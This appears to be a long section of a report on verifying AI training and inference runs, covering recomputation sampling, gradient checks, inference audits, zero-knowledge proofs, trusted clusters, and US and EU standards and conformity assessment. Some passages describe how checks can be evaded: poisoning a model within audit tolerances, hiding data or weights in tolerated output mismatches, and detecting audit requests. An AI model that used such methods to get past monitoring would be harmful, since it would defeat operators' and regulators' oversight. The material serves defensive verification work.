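The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. If a fault flips the top bit of the exponent in the BF16 number 0.5, the value becomes about 1.7 × 10^38, and the training run will probably fail within moments. If it flips the last bit of the number 1, the value becomes 1.0078. That change is one BF16 step, the same size as a harmless rounding difference, so a test that tolerates rounding differences would accept it.

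This is a strong practical argument for bit-identical reruns on the same model of chip. If correct chips of one model always agree to the last bit, any disagreement points to a fault, and a third chip can show which of the two is wrong. The rerun has to use a different physical chip, because a defective one may repeat the same mistake. Without determinism, the hospital's engineers could not tell a faulty chip from ordinary variation.

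ETSI describes a module for detecting hardware abnormalities, but only in an informative annex. Meanwhile, an operator could run known calculations on idle accelerators and compare the answers. The hospital would only need to repeat the test of 2,000 scans on a second set of accelerators of the same model and record both hashes. This takes little compute, but it covers only the test. An error during fine-tuning would already be in the weights, so both sets of accelerators would reproduce its effects.

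## Can a run be checked without trusting the chip maker?

Repeating a computation on other hardware can expose a dishonest operator as well as a faulty chip, so it is a possible alternative to attestation, which depends on a key that the chip's manufacturer controls. The hospital may trust the manufacturer to protect that key and build in no hidden access, but a government probably won't trust a rival country's manufacturer to do so. A standard that accepts only attestation also excludes accelerators that compute correctly but don't support it.

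In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya doubts that rival states will ever trust the same chip. Researchers have shown that a saboteur can build a backdoor into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its transistors, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

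### Recomputing part of a training run

In 2021, as Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, recounts, Jia and colleagues proposed Proof-of-Learning. The trainer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used, so that a checker can later repeat parts of the run. If the hospital suspected the operator of skipping some of the training, a check in the style of recent versions would go like this:

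1. The hospital and the operator agree on the starting model, scans, settings and random seed.
2. During training, the operator saves checkpoints, which contain the weights and anything else needed to resume.
3. The operator hashes the checkpoints into a Merkle tree and publishes the root, so it cannot change them later.
4. A random draw selects the segments to check.
5. The checker loads the checkpoint at the start of each selected segment, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

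The draw has to come after the operator publishes the root. Otherwise, the operator could train honestly on the selected segments and fake the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) takes its randomness from a number that does not yet exist when the operator publishes the root, such as the hash of a blockchain's next block. In its scheme, the operator also publishes a root after every pass through the data, so it can delete the checkpoints that the draw did not select.

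### How many segments to check

Suppose that a fraction f of the segments is false, and that recomputing a false segment always exposes it. Each random pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on an honest segment, so with k picks:

> chance of catching at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks catch at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. If 0.1 per cent are false, the same probability takes about 3,000 checks. For a given percentage of false segments, the number of checks does not depend on the length of the run, so the share of segments to check falls as runs grow. Three hundred checks cover 30 per cent of a run with 1,000 segments and 0.03 per cent of a run with a million.

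The regulator could use the same method to check the hospital. Suppose the hospital improved its score by secretly training on 200 of the test scans. Training on them twelve times in batches of 64 takes about 38 updates, or 0.5 per cent of the run's 7,500. If each update is a segment, the regulator has about a 78 per cent chance of catching the hospital with 300 checks, and about a 95 per cent chance with 600. But if the hospital could cheat with only one false update, 300 checks would find it 4 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore works best against cheating that takes many steps, such as skipping work to save money.

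Shorter segments also need more storage. Saving a one-gigabyte checkpoint after every update would take 7.5 terabytes. For a run this small, the regulator could repeat all 24 accelerator-hours instead of sampling.

### Recent experiments on training

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested a check that works when the trainer and checker use different chips. It compares gradients, which are the adjustments training calculates for each weight. They measured how much gradients differed between honest runs on ten types of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and set the check's limits at three times those differences. In the segments they checked, the check caught every case of skipped data, reused old updates, undeclared lower precision and altered inputs.

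Su and colleagues estimate that having a committee of five checkers recompute 5 per cent of the segments in a million-step run would add 14.3 per cent to the computing. Each segment is 2,000 steps long, so the committee would check 25 segments out of 500. By the formula, 25 checks have only a 22 per cent chance of catching a trainer who falsified 1 per cent of the segments. Su and colleagues make up for this with a deposit that the trainer loses if caught, about 490 dollars in their example. This may deter an operator that wants to save on computing. To set a deposit that deters sabotage, the hospital would have to guess how much a hidden flaw was worth to the operator.

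The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of segments audited. The original limits wrongly rejected at most 0.43 per cent of honest steps. The tripled limits rejected none in most tests, but up to 1.1 per cent when Su and colleagues applied limits from one dataset to another. At that rate, an audit of 25 honest segments has a 24 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, and an audit of 300 has a 96 per cent chance. A standard would therefore need to specify what happens after a mismatch, such as rerunning the segment on a third machine.

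*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves most of the checking to the trainer's own machine. The software records a short fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, and replays about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random. The fingerprint at the end of one update must match the one at the start of the next, so the trainer cannot swap the model in between. On a language model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The system almost always detected added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. A 2023 method by Choi and colleagues, which infers the training data from what a model has memorised, could not reliably detect added data.

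A replay rate of 1 per cent is too low for the hospital's short run, where it would catch the 38 false updates only 32 per cent of the time. A rate of 8 per cent would catch them about 96 per cent of the time.

The larger concern is that the practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's machine and holds the signing keys. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge this program's behaviour or extract its code. Their method removes the need for the chip maker's key but requires trust in software controlled by the trainer being checked.

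### What fits inside a tolerance

A tolerance that lets small defects through also leaves room for deliberate falsification. Su and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the limits and, at each training step, pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the check allowed. The attacker targeted the correct predictions the model was least sure of. With no check, the attack changed 86 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the model. In a separate test on an image classifier, a similar attack reduced overall accuracy only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent. The hospital's model could therefore learn to miss certain tumours while still scoring about 91.4 per cent.

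Proof-of-Learning stopped this attack on a language model when each segment was one step long, but the attack succeeded every time with 2,000-step segments. Honest runs drift further apart over a longer segment, so the checker has to allow a greater distance between the two sets of weights. A single figure for distance can also hide a large change to a few weights. On the image classifier, the attack succeeded 60 per cent of the time even with one-step segments.

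The gradient limits blocked the attack in every test. This is good evidence that they work against one strong attack, but Su and colleagues warn that the limits may not hold after substantial changes to the model, software or hardware.

Exact recomputation leaves no tolerance for a cheat to exploit. In the study of bit-exact inference described earlier, Cankaya lists ways to cheat within a tolerance, such as hiding messages in a model's outputs, modifying the serving software or adding undeclared requests to a batch. Software and batch size both affect rounding, so an exact comparison can expose changes to either.

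### Checking the answers a model gives

A check on training does not show which model the operator serves afterwards. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the tested services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights. One motive is to save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits.

*DiFR* describes a check for language models in which the provider and checker first agree on a random seed. The provider generates an answer, and the checker runs the prompt and answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which is faster than generating the answer again. The checker works out which token it would have chosen at each position and, where the provider chose another, measures how much lower that token scored. It then averages the results and compares them with those from honest runs.

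Over 98 per cent of tokens normally match exactly. With 300 tokens, the check almost perfectly distinguished 4-bit quantization from honest service. A subtler change, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest runs came from several types of GPU, the basic score could no longer reliably detect a small change in one model's randomness setting. Allowing more kinds of hardware in a standard may therefore weaken the check.

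The tolerated mismatches can also carry hidden information. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), each can encode up to log2 of the vocabulary size in bits, or 17 bits for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. If 2 per cent of tokens may differ freely, a million tokens can carry about 40 kilobytes. That is enough to leak some patient records, but leaking a one-gigabyte model would take about 24 billion tokens. *DiFR* found that usually only two or three alternatives are plausible, so rejecting implausible tokens reduces the capacity.

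The checker needs the model's weights, so the hospital could not use this method if the developer kept them private. The provider must also let customers set the random seed. Customers can avoid needing a seed by turning randomness off, but a dishonest provider could recognise such requests and use the proper model only for them. The hospital's X-ray model produces confidence scores instead of text. The hospital could compare those scores in a similar way, but would first have to measure how much they vary between honest runs.

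### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show a checker that a computation is correct without revealing its private inputs. The prover first publishes commitments, which fix the weights and data without disclosing them. It then writes the computation as a large set of equations and proves that it has values satisfying all of them. A wrong multiplication would violate an equation, so the checker does not need to trust the chip.

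Such proofs can cover a model's answer or every update in a training run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) also describes proofs of a single property, such as that a committed model reaches a claimed value of its training objective on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation required for this proof does not depend on how long the training took. With a similar proof of accuracy, the regulator could test the hospital's model on new scans without the developer handing over the weights.

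*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) comes closest to the hospital's run. Its proof fails if the trainer uses data outside the approved set, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings, and it keeps the training examples secret. But the proof holds only within approximation tolerances, because proof systems work with integers while accelerators use floating-point numbers. Cankaya calls reproducing an accelerator's exact rounding inside a proof an open problem. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the training method also remains visible because the proof encodes it. A developer might regard the method as a trade secret.

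The main obstacle is the time these proofs take. *zkDL* (2023) introduced the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Liu and Sharma cite a time of just under a second per update for a 10-million-parameter model, and consider such methods usually too slow to be practical.

For inference, *DiFR* cites a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a 2,000-token answer one token at a time would take about 18 days, but newer systems prove a whole generated sequence at once. Cankaya assumes that one 803-second proof covers a whole request. On that assumption, an operator with 200,000 GPUs could set aside 100 of them and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the checker could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.028 per cent of requests broke the rules. Sampled proofs of inference may therefore be practical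 for 13-billion-parameter models. Cankaya estimates that each proof would take ten times as much computation for a model 100 times larger, but this extrapolates from much smaller models.

### A cluster that both sides trust

A simpler solution is to repeat the computation on machines that both parties trust. In 2023, Shavit proposed this for regulating AI training because, as Ansari explains, zero-knowledge proofs were too inefficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that partial re-running in a mutually trusted data centre can verify practically every property of a training run, because the operator hands over the full record. The data centre therefore receives the training data and weights. The hospital, developer and regulator could probably agree on an accredited laboratory, but rival states would find it much harder to agree on one.

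Cankaya proposes to replace the trusted cluster with several that check one another:

1. Devices on the data centre's network connections send hashes of the traffic to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The verifier later selects some hashes at random, and the operator feeds the matching data into an isolated facility inside its own data centre.
3. At least three small clusters from different suppliers repeat the computation. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
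4. A result leaves the facility only if the clusters agree, and both sides see exactly what leaves.

The heavy computation can run on untrusted accelerators. A simple trusted device sends them the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so a compromised accelerator cannot copy it. The device then compares their output with the claimed result.

The clusters must agree exactly, so the scheme depends on different hardware being able to reproduce the same computation exactly. It also needs guards and physical inspections. Cankaya expects the system would have to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent, but these are targets for a draft design.

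### Verification between states

All these methods check runs that somebody has declared. They would not reveal the hospital's nineteen unreported tuning runs or a state's secret data centre. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, therefore combine six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features in the chips
- taps on the network between chips
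- sensors that measure, for example, power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would show whether the declared runs account for all the computing in a data centre, much as the operator's bill could reveal the hospital's missing runs. Baker and colleagues find a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the three technical layers until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people need less preparation, but it is unclear how effective those layers would be.

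In April 2026, Ansari rated twenty hardware-level mechanisms for readiness, including these:

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable for coarse detection |
| Remote attestation with commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Remote attestation that withstands hostile states | Requires research and development |
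| Proof of training | Requires research and development |
| Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties | Speculative |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The label "requires research and development" means a mechanism is plausible but has no working prototype. That label is already too pessimistic for proof of training on small models, since the systems by Su and colleagues and by Liu and Sharma appeared later in 2026. But neither team has tested its system on a frontier training run or against a state adversary.

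### What a standard could accept as evidence

| Method | Acceptable evidence | Not yet ready |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputed segments | The root published before the draw, the selected checkpoints and the checker's comparison | Agreed tolerances across chip makers; privacy for training data during a check |
| Checks on served answers | Seeds, outputs and scores against a reference copy | Checks by customers who lack the weights |
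| Cryptographic proofs | Proofs for small models or sampled requests | Affordable proofs of large training runs; exact floating-point arithmetic |
| Neutral cluster | A signed report from a laboratory that all parties accept | A facility that rival states would accept |

The hospital group could add recomputation to its purchasing rules without naming any chip maker:

> The supplier shall support its account of a training run with hardware attestation or recomputation. If it uses recomputation, the supplier shall commit to every checkpoint before a random draw selects the segments to recompute. A checker independent of the supplier shall recompute enough segments to have at least a 95 per cent chance of detecting falsification if 1 per cent of the run's segments are falsified.

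The rules would also need to set the tolerance and the procedure to follow after a mismatch. The 1 per cent threshold is only an example, and would be too high to reliably catch the secret training on test scans.

This clause would let a maker whose chips lack attestation compete, but it covers only proof that the training ran as stated. Recomputation cannot show whether an administrator copied the scans during the job. The checker also has to see the training data, and Su and colleagues leave privacy during audits to future work. The hospital would therefore still need the earlier clause on protecting its data, and a checker legally allowed to handle patients' scans.

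## Who requires these properties, and how is compliance judged?

The hospital group can impose its purchasing clauses only on suppliers that want its business. A government can do the same on a much larger scale, or pass a law that binds everyone. The United States relies mostly on guidance and purchasing. The European Union passed the AI Act, but as of December 2026 its rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, and most of the supporting standards are unfinished.

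### American guidance and federal contracts

In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan with over 90 policy actions, one of which is to create "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". According to the American National Standards Institute's summary, *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan gives the lead to the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST. It places no duty on data centre operators.

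The draft by Guo and Tomlinson responds to this recommendation. Comments closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a revised or final version since. In related work, NIST and two other agencies released ten voluntary practices in October for incidents in which AI agents break their operators' rules during training or evaluation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST also plans to examine its guidance on managing logs, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* lists provenance and forensic evidence among the subjects NIST might add. Adding them would help the hospital's regulator.

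Federal agencies can make such guidance binding by writing it into contracts. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, gives two precedents. Federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, require contractors to implement SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. Some purchases also require SP 800-161, which covers supply chains. If NIST finishes its data-centre guidance and a federal hospital makes it a condition of renting accelerators, an operator will have to follow it to win the contract. A private hospital would benefit only if the operator applied the guidance to all its customers, and large cloud companies often run separate sites for government work.

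Congress has started to use the same method for military purchases. The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors.

Voluntary guidance can also matter in court. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* says regulators and plaintiffs might come to treat another NIST draft, a cybersecurity profile for AI, as a benchmark. For example, if patients' scans leaked from a data centre, the patients' lawyers could ask why the operator had ignored NIST's advice. This is a prediction by lawyers that no court has yet tested for AI infrastructure.

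The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AI Security and Innovation Act*, dated 16 June 2026, would set up a centre within NIST to support voluntary standards on matters including data-centre security and hardware security mechanisms. The draft does not mention provenance or reproducibility. The centre would have no power to regulate. Information that a company gave it would be exempt from public disclosure, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities.

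### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places most of its duties on the provider of an AI system, not on the operator of the data centre. If the hospital is in the EU and starts supplying its tuned model to other hospitals, it becomes a provider. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment, according to National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. The third party is a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority. Software that reads X-rays for diagnosis normally needs such an assessment under the EU's medical device rules, so the hospital's model would be high-risk.

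The JRC, the European Commission's research service, lists nine subjects on which high-risk systems must meet requirements. Three bear directly on infrastructure:

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Whether a training run counts; what happens to older logs |
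| Technical documentation | The provider describes the computing resources used for training and testing and the hardware on which the system will run, and keeps the description for ten years | Serial numbers, firmware versions and attestation evidence |
| Cybersecurity | The system resists attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance, including by poisoning its training data | Which protections the data centre needs |

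If a regulator inspected a hospital's AI system after a year, the hospital might already have deleted its early logs, which could be lawful under the AI Act alone. The documentation would still exist, but it might describe the training hardware only as "eight accelerators for three hours". The Act's closest requirement to reproducibility is that a high-risk system perform consistently throughout its lifetime, and it does not require anyone to be able to repeat a test.

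The hospital would have to get everything else from the operator by contract. It has some time to negotiate, because an amendment adopted in 2026 postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by twelve months, to 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The rules for stand-alone high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, were delayed by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027.

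### Harmonised standards

The Act states its requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards committees for general and electrical subjects. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider that follows it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). Bisconti and Galisai explain that this shifts the burden of proof. The hospital can point to a shared method instead of defending its own approach in detail. An annex to each standard shows which clause supports which provision of the law, and independent consultants appointed by the Commission review it.

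CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The amending law gives the delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. By late October 2026, only one harmonised standard had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). EN 18286 covers how the hospital organises its work, so complying with it would not create a presumption that the hospital's logs or security are adequate.

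The two drafts most relevant to infrastructure entered public enquiry in May 2026. CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covers logging, and Smith describes it as the European counterpart of the ISO/IEC logging standard. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) covers cybersecurity and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a given technical or organisational solution achieves a security goal. If the final text does this well, assessors will have criteria that ETSI's platform specification lacks. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* does not include compute infrastructure among the areas for which the Commission has requested standards.

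To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on delayed standards if the enquiry on a draft is positive. They will deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. This is reasonable when a legal deadline is close, but a known mistake could remain in the first version, and providers who follow that version might get a legal presumption of compliance.

### Where the ETSI documents fit

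ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), known as EN 304 223, is a European Standard. National standards bodies had to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard by 30 September 2026. This status does not make it law or create a presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports.

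Several of its provisions would still help the hospital. Developers "shall" publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they release, so the hospital could confirm it had received the right X-ray model. They "shall" also keep an audit trail covering models and datasets. Anyone who plans to use a released model "shall" rerun evaluations on it first, though ETSI does not specify how closely the results must match. The provision on cloud services is weaker. Organisations only "should" ensure that their contracts with cloud operators support compliance, even though the hospital depends on such a contract for most of its evidence.

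ETSI's *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) ranks lower than a European Standard because it is a Technical Specification, which national bodies do not have to adopt. It also recommends, but does not require, that a platform support EN 304 223. ETSI could still promote it, as it did EN 304 223, which began as a Technical Specification in April 2025 and became a European Standard eight months later.

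A Chinese national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45958-2025, sets out a security framework for AI computing platforms. The "T" marks it as recommended, so it too is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

### Ways to show conformity

Whatever the document, someone has to judge whether a platform meets it. The usual methods differ in who makes that judgement:

| Method | Who judges | What the hospital learns |
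|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The supplier | The supplier accepts responsibility for a general claim |
| Conformance form | The supplier, provision by provision | Which provisions the supplier claims to meet and which it does not |
| Third-party audit | An independent assessor | What the assessor found on the machines and dates examined |
| Certification | A certification body, based on test or audit results | The product or organisation met a published scheme's rules |
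| Machine-checked evidence | Software that applies fixed rules | The state of particular machines, checked as often as necessary |

EU product law uses several of these. Bisconti and Galisai describe procedures ranging from internal control, in which the provider assesses itself, to full quality assurance with a third party. The hospital could not escape the Act by using internal control, the mildest procedure. According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines confirm that a product can still be high-risk if its manufacturer chooses internal control.

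An audit can be out of date within weeks because operators update firmware and developers retrain models. In January, ETSI (2026) announced TS 104 008, a specification for continuous conformity assessment. An organisation translates each legal requirement into measurable criteria that software can read, and the software collects evidence and reports failures as they occur. For the hospital's platform, a program could check every hour that remote root login was disabled and that the latest log still extended the previous one. It could not check whether an environment was "secure and isolated" until someone had defined those words. ETSI's announcement reports no trials, so it is unclear how many requirements can be translated this way.

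### From a clause to a certificate

ETSI's standard for consumer devices, EN 303 645, shows how the whole process can work, since it has a companion test specification, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* explains. Consider the rule on default passwords for a home camera:

1. **Clause.** Once the camera is in use, any password must be unique to that camera or chosen by its owner.
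2. **Declaration.** The maker marks this provision as supported on the conformance form. It also describes how the camera creates passwords.
3. **Test.** A laboratory checks that the described method would satisfy the clause, then checks that real cameras behave as described.
4. **Verdict.** The laboratory records a pass or a failure for the provision.
5. **Certificate.** A certification body whose scheme uses the standard reviews the results and issues a certificate for that model of camera.

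The same process does not work for secure boot on an AI platform. The specification has a "shall" clause for secure boot, but ETSI provides no form for the platform's own requirements, and the consumer form it reproduces lists secure boot only as a recommendation. An operator could truthfully answer that its platform lacked secure boot, and the form would show no failure even though the platform violated the specification.

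The third step is missing altogether. ETSI has planned TS 104 216, a companion specification for assessing conformity with EN 304 223. It was still in development in January 2026, according to Wired-Gov, which republishes British government announcements. Until a similar document exists for platforms, a certificate would depend on tests that each laboratory devised for itself.

Even a good certificate would not be enough for the hospital, because it would cover a model of server as the laboratory tested it, while the hospital's run took place on one particular server, perhaps with newer firmware. The certification body could solve this by listing the hashes of the tested firmware, which the hospital's verifier could use as reference values. The certificate would then show that an independent laboratory had tested this firmware, and attestation would show that the hospital's server had loaded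 it.

### What older standards miss

Operators already follow general security standards, so they do not have to wait for new ones. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveys widely used documents and examines where each one's assumptions about architecture, points of enforcement and visibility fail in an AI data centre. The documents include NIST's SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a type of auditor's report on a service company's controls.

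It concluded that none of the common standards was designed for AI training, though many of their controls still apply and remain essential. Access control and staff training, for example, matter as much in an AI data centre as in any other. The report identified six gaps, some of which the 2026 documents partly address:

| Gap | The problem | Coverage in the 2026 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Most data moves between accelerators inside the network, where ordinary inspection tools cannot keep watch | ETSI requires ways to separate traffic when users reach accelerators remotely |
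| Management systems | An attacker who controls them can spread across a whole cluster | Guo and Tomlinson analyse the threat |
| Hardware and firmware | There are more components to trust and few suppliers to choose from | ETSI requires secure boot; Guo and Tomlinson leave the supply chain to a separate initiative |
| Checkpoints | Each one is both a backup and a portable copy of the model | ETSI requires confidentiality for stored models but only recommends integrity checks |
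| Detection and response | Monitoring may be too slow for the traffic, and stopping a run wastes expensive computing time | ETSI recommends detection of intrusions and anomalies |
| Physical security | Spies may learn secrets from signals that equipment gives off | ETSI sets no requirement on such signals |

These gaps are plausible, and Guo and Tomlinson independently describe several of the same problems. But the think tank compared documents and did not test data centres, so its report cannot show how often the gaps lead to breaches. It also considered only data centres where one organisation owns everything and trains frontier models. The hospital shares its data centre with organisations it doesn't know, so it faces a further problem that the report doesn't cover.

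The Foundation for American Innovation advises operators to start from NIST's high-impact baseline, a proven set of controls for systems where a breach could be catastrophic, and write an overlay for accelerators. This approach is sensible because operators and auditors already know the controls, and a new standard would take years. Mondaq reports that NIST has also chosen overlays for particular uses of AI, such as fine-tuning predictive models and running agents.

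However, NIST may choose a lower starting point for data centres. The overlay that Guo and Tomlinson intend to draw on starts from the moderate baseline, which has 287 controls, compared with 370 in the high-impact baseline. The larger set may suit a laboratory whose model weights a foreign government wants to steal, but for a small company that rents accelerators to hospitals, the 83 extra controls could be a heavy burden with limited benefit.

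### Adoption and cost

There is no published evidence that any operator conforms to ETSI's platform specification or that anyone certifies platforms against it, which is unsurprising because the specification dates from May 2026. Operators cannot yet formally adopt NIST's draft.

EN 304 223 has progressed further, but mostly in formal adoption. Standards bodies in Estonia, Slovenia and other countries adopted it around the turn of the year, as they were obliged to do. Wired-Gov reported that the British government planned to align its own code of practice with it. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, expects organisations to cite it in procurement and supplier requirements, but there are no figures on how many have done so. The only usage figure for any of the main documents is TRACE's download count, which is weak evidence of use.

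There is almost as little evidence on cost. In *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, Mills (2026) gives an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, and attributes it to the European Commission. Even if the figure is right, it applies to the AI system and its provider, and does not include what a data centre would spend on new hardware, audits or slower computation.

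Whatever the amount, part of it will be fixed, which hurts small operators most. Suppose audits and paperwork cost €200,000 a year and each accelerator is rented out for 8,000 hours a year. An operator with 10,000 accelerators would spend a quarter of a cent per accelerator-hour, while one with 100 would spend 25 cents, or 10 per cent of a €2.50 hourly price. A rule that raised costs this unevenly could drive small operators out and leave the hospital with fewer suppliers, even if the rule named no vendor.

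### Voluntary standards or mandates?

Much of the technology is too unsettled for detailed mandates. If a 2024 law had required operators to use commercial trusted execution environments for protection against their own technicians, it would have mandated a safeguard that researchers defeated with cheap equipment a year later. Standards writers can correct such a mistake faster than a parliament can. Mandates also do not remove the need for standards. The EU passed the AI Act before the necessary standards were ready, and had to postpone part of it as a result.

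Voluntary standards depend on buyers who can recognise good suppliers and switch to them. A hospital cannot see whether its compute operator clears accelerator memory between tenants. An operator that skips this step saves a little time, while the patients bear the risk. Buyers also cannot easily put pressure on hardware makers because, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out, there are so few of them. A careless operator may therefore lose no customers, so there is a good case for making some requirements mandatory.

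Governments could begin by requiring measures that are cheap, well understood and easy to test. These include clearing memory, disabling remote root access, recording which accelerators and firmware versions a job used, and depositing a hash of the operator's logs with a third party. None of these measures requires a particular maker's chip. Requirements for combined attestation or for recomputing training runs could stay in contracts for sensitive work until laboratories have agreed on how to test them.

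Governments could also reduce the burden on small operators without exempting them. Patients' scans are as sensitive in a small data centre as in a large one. A server maker could pay once to have its hardware and firmware certified, and every operator that bought the server could reuse the result. A small operator would then pay only for an assessment of what it controls, such as administrator accounts and logs.
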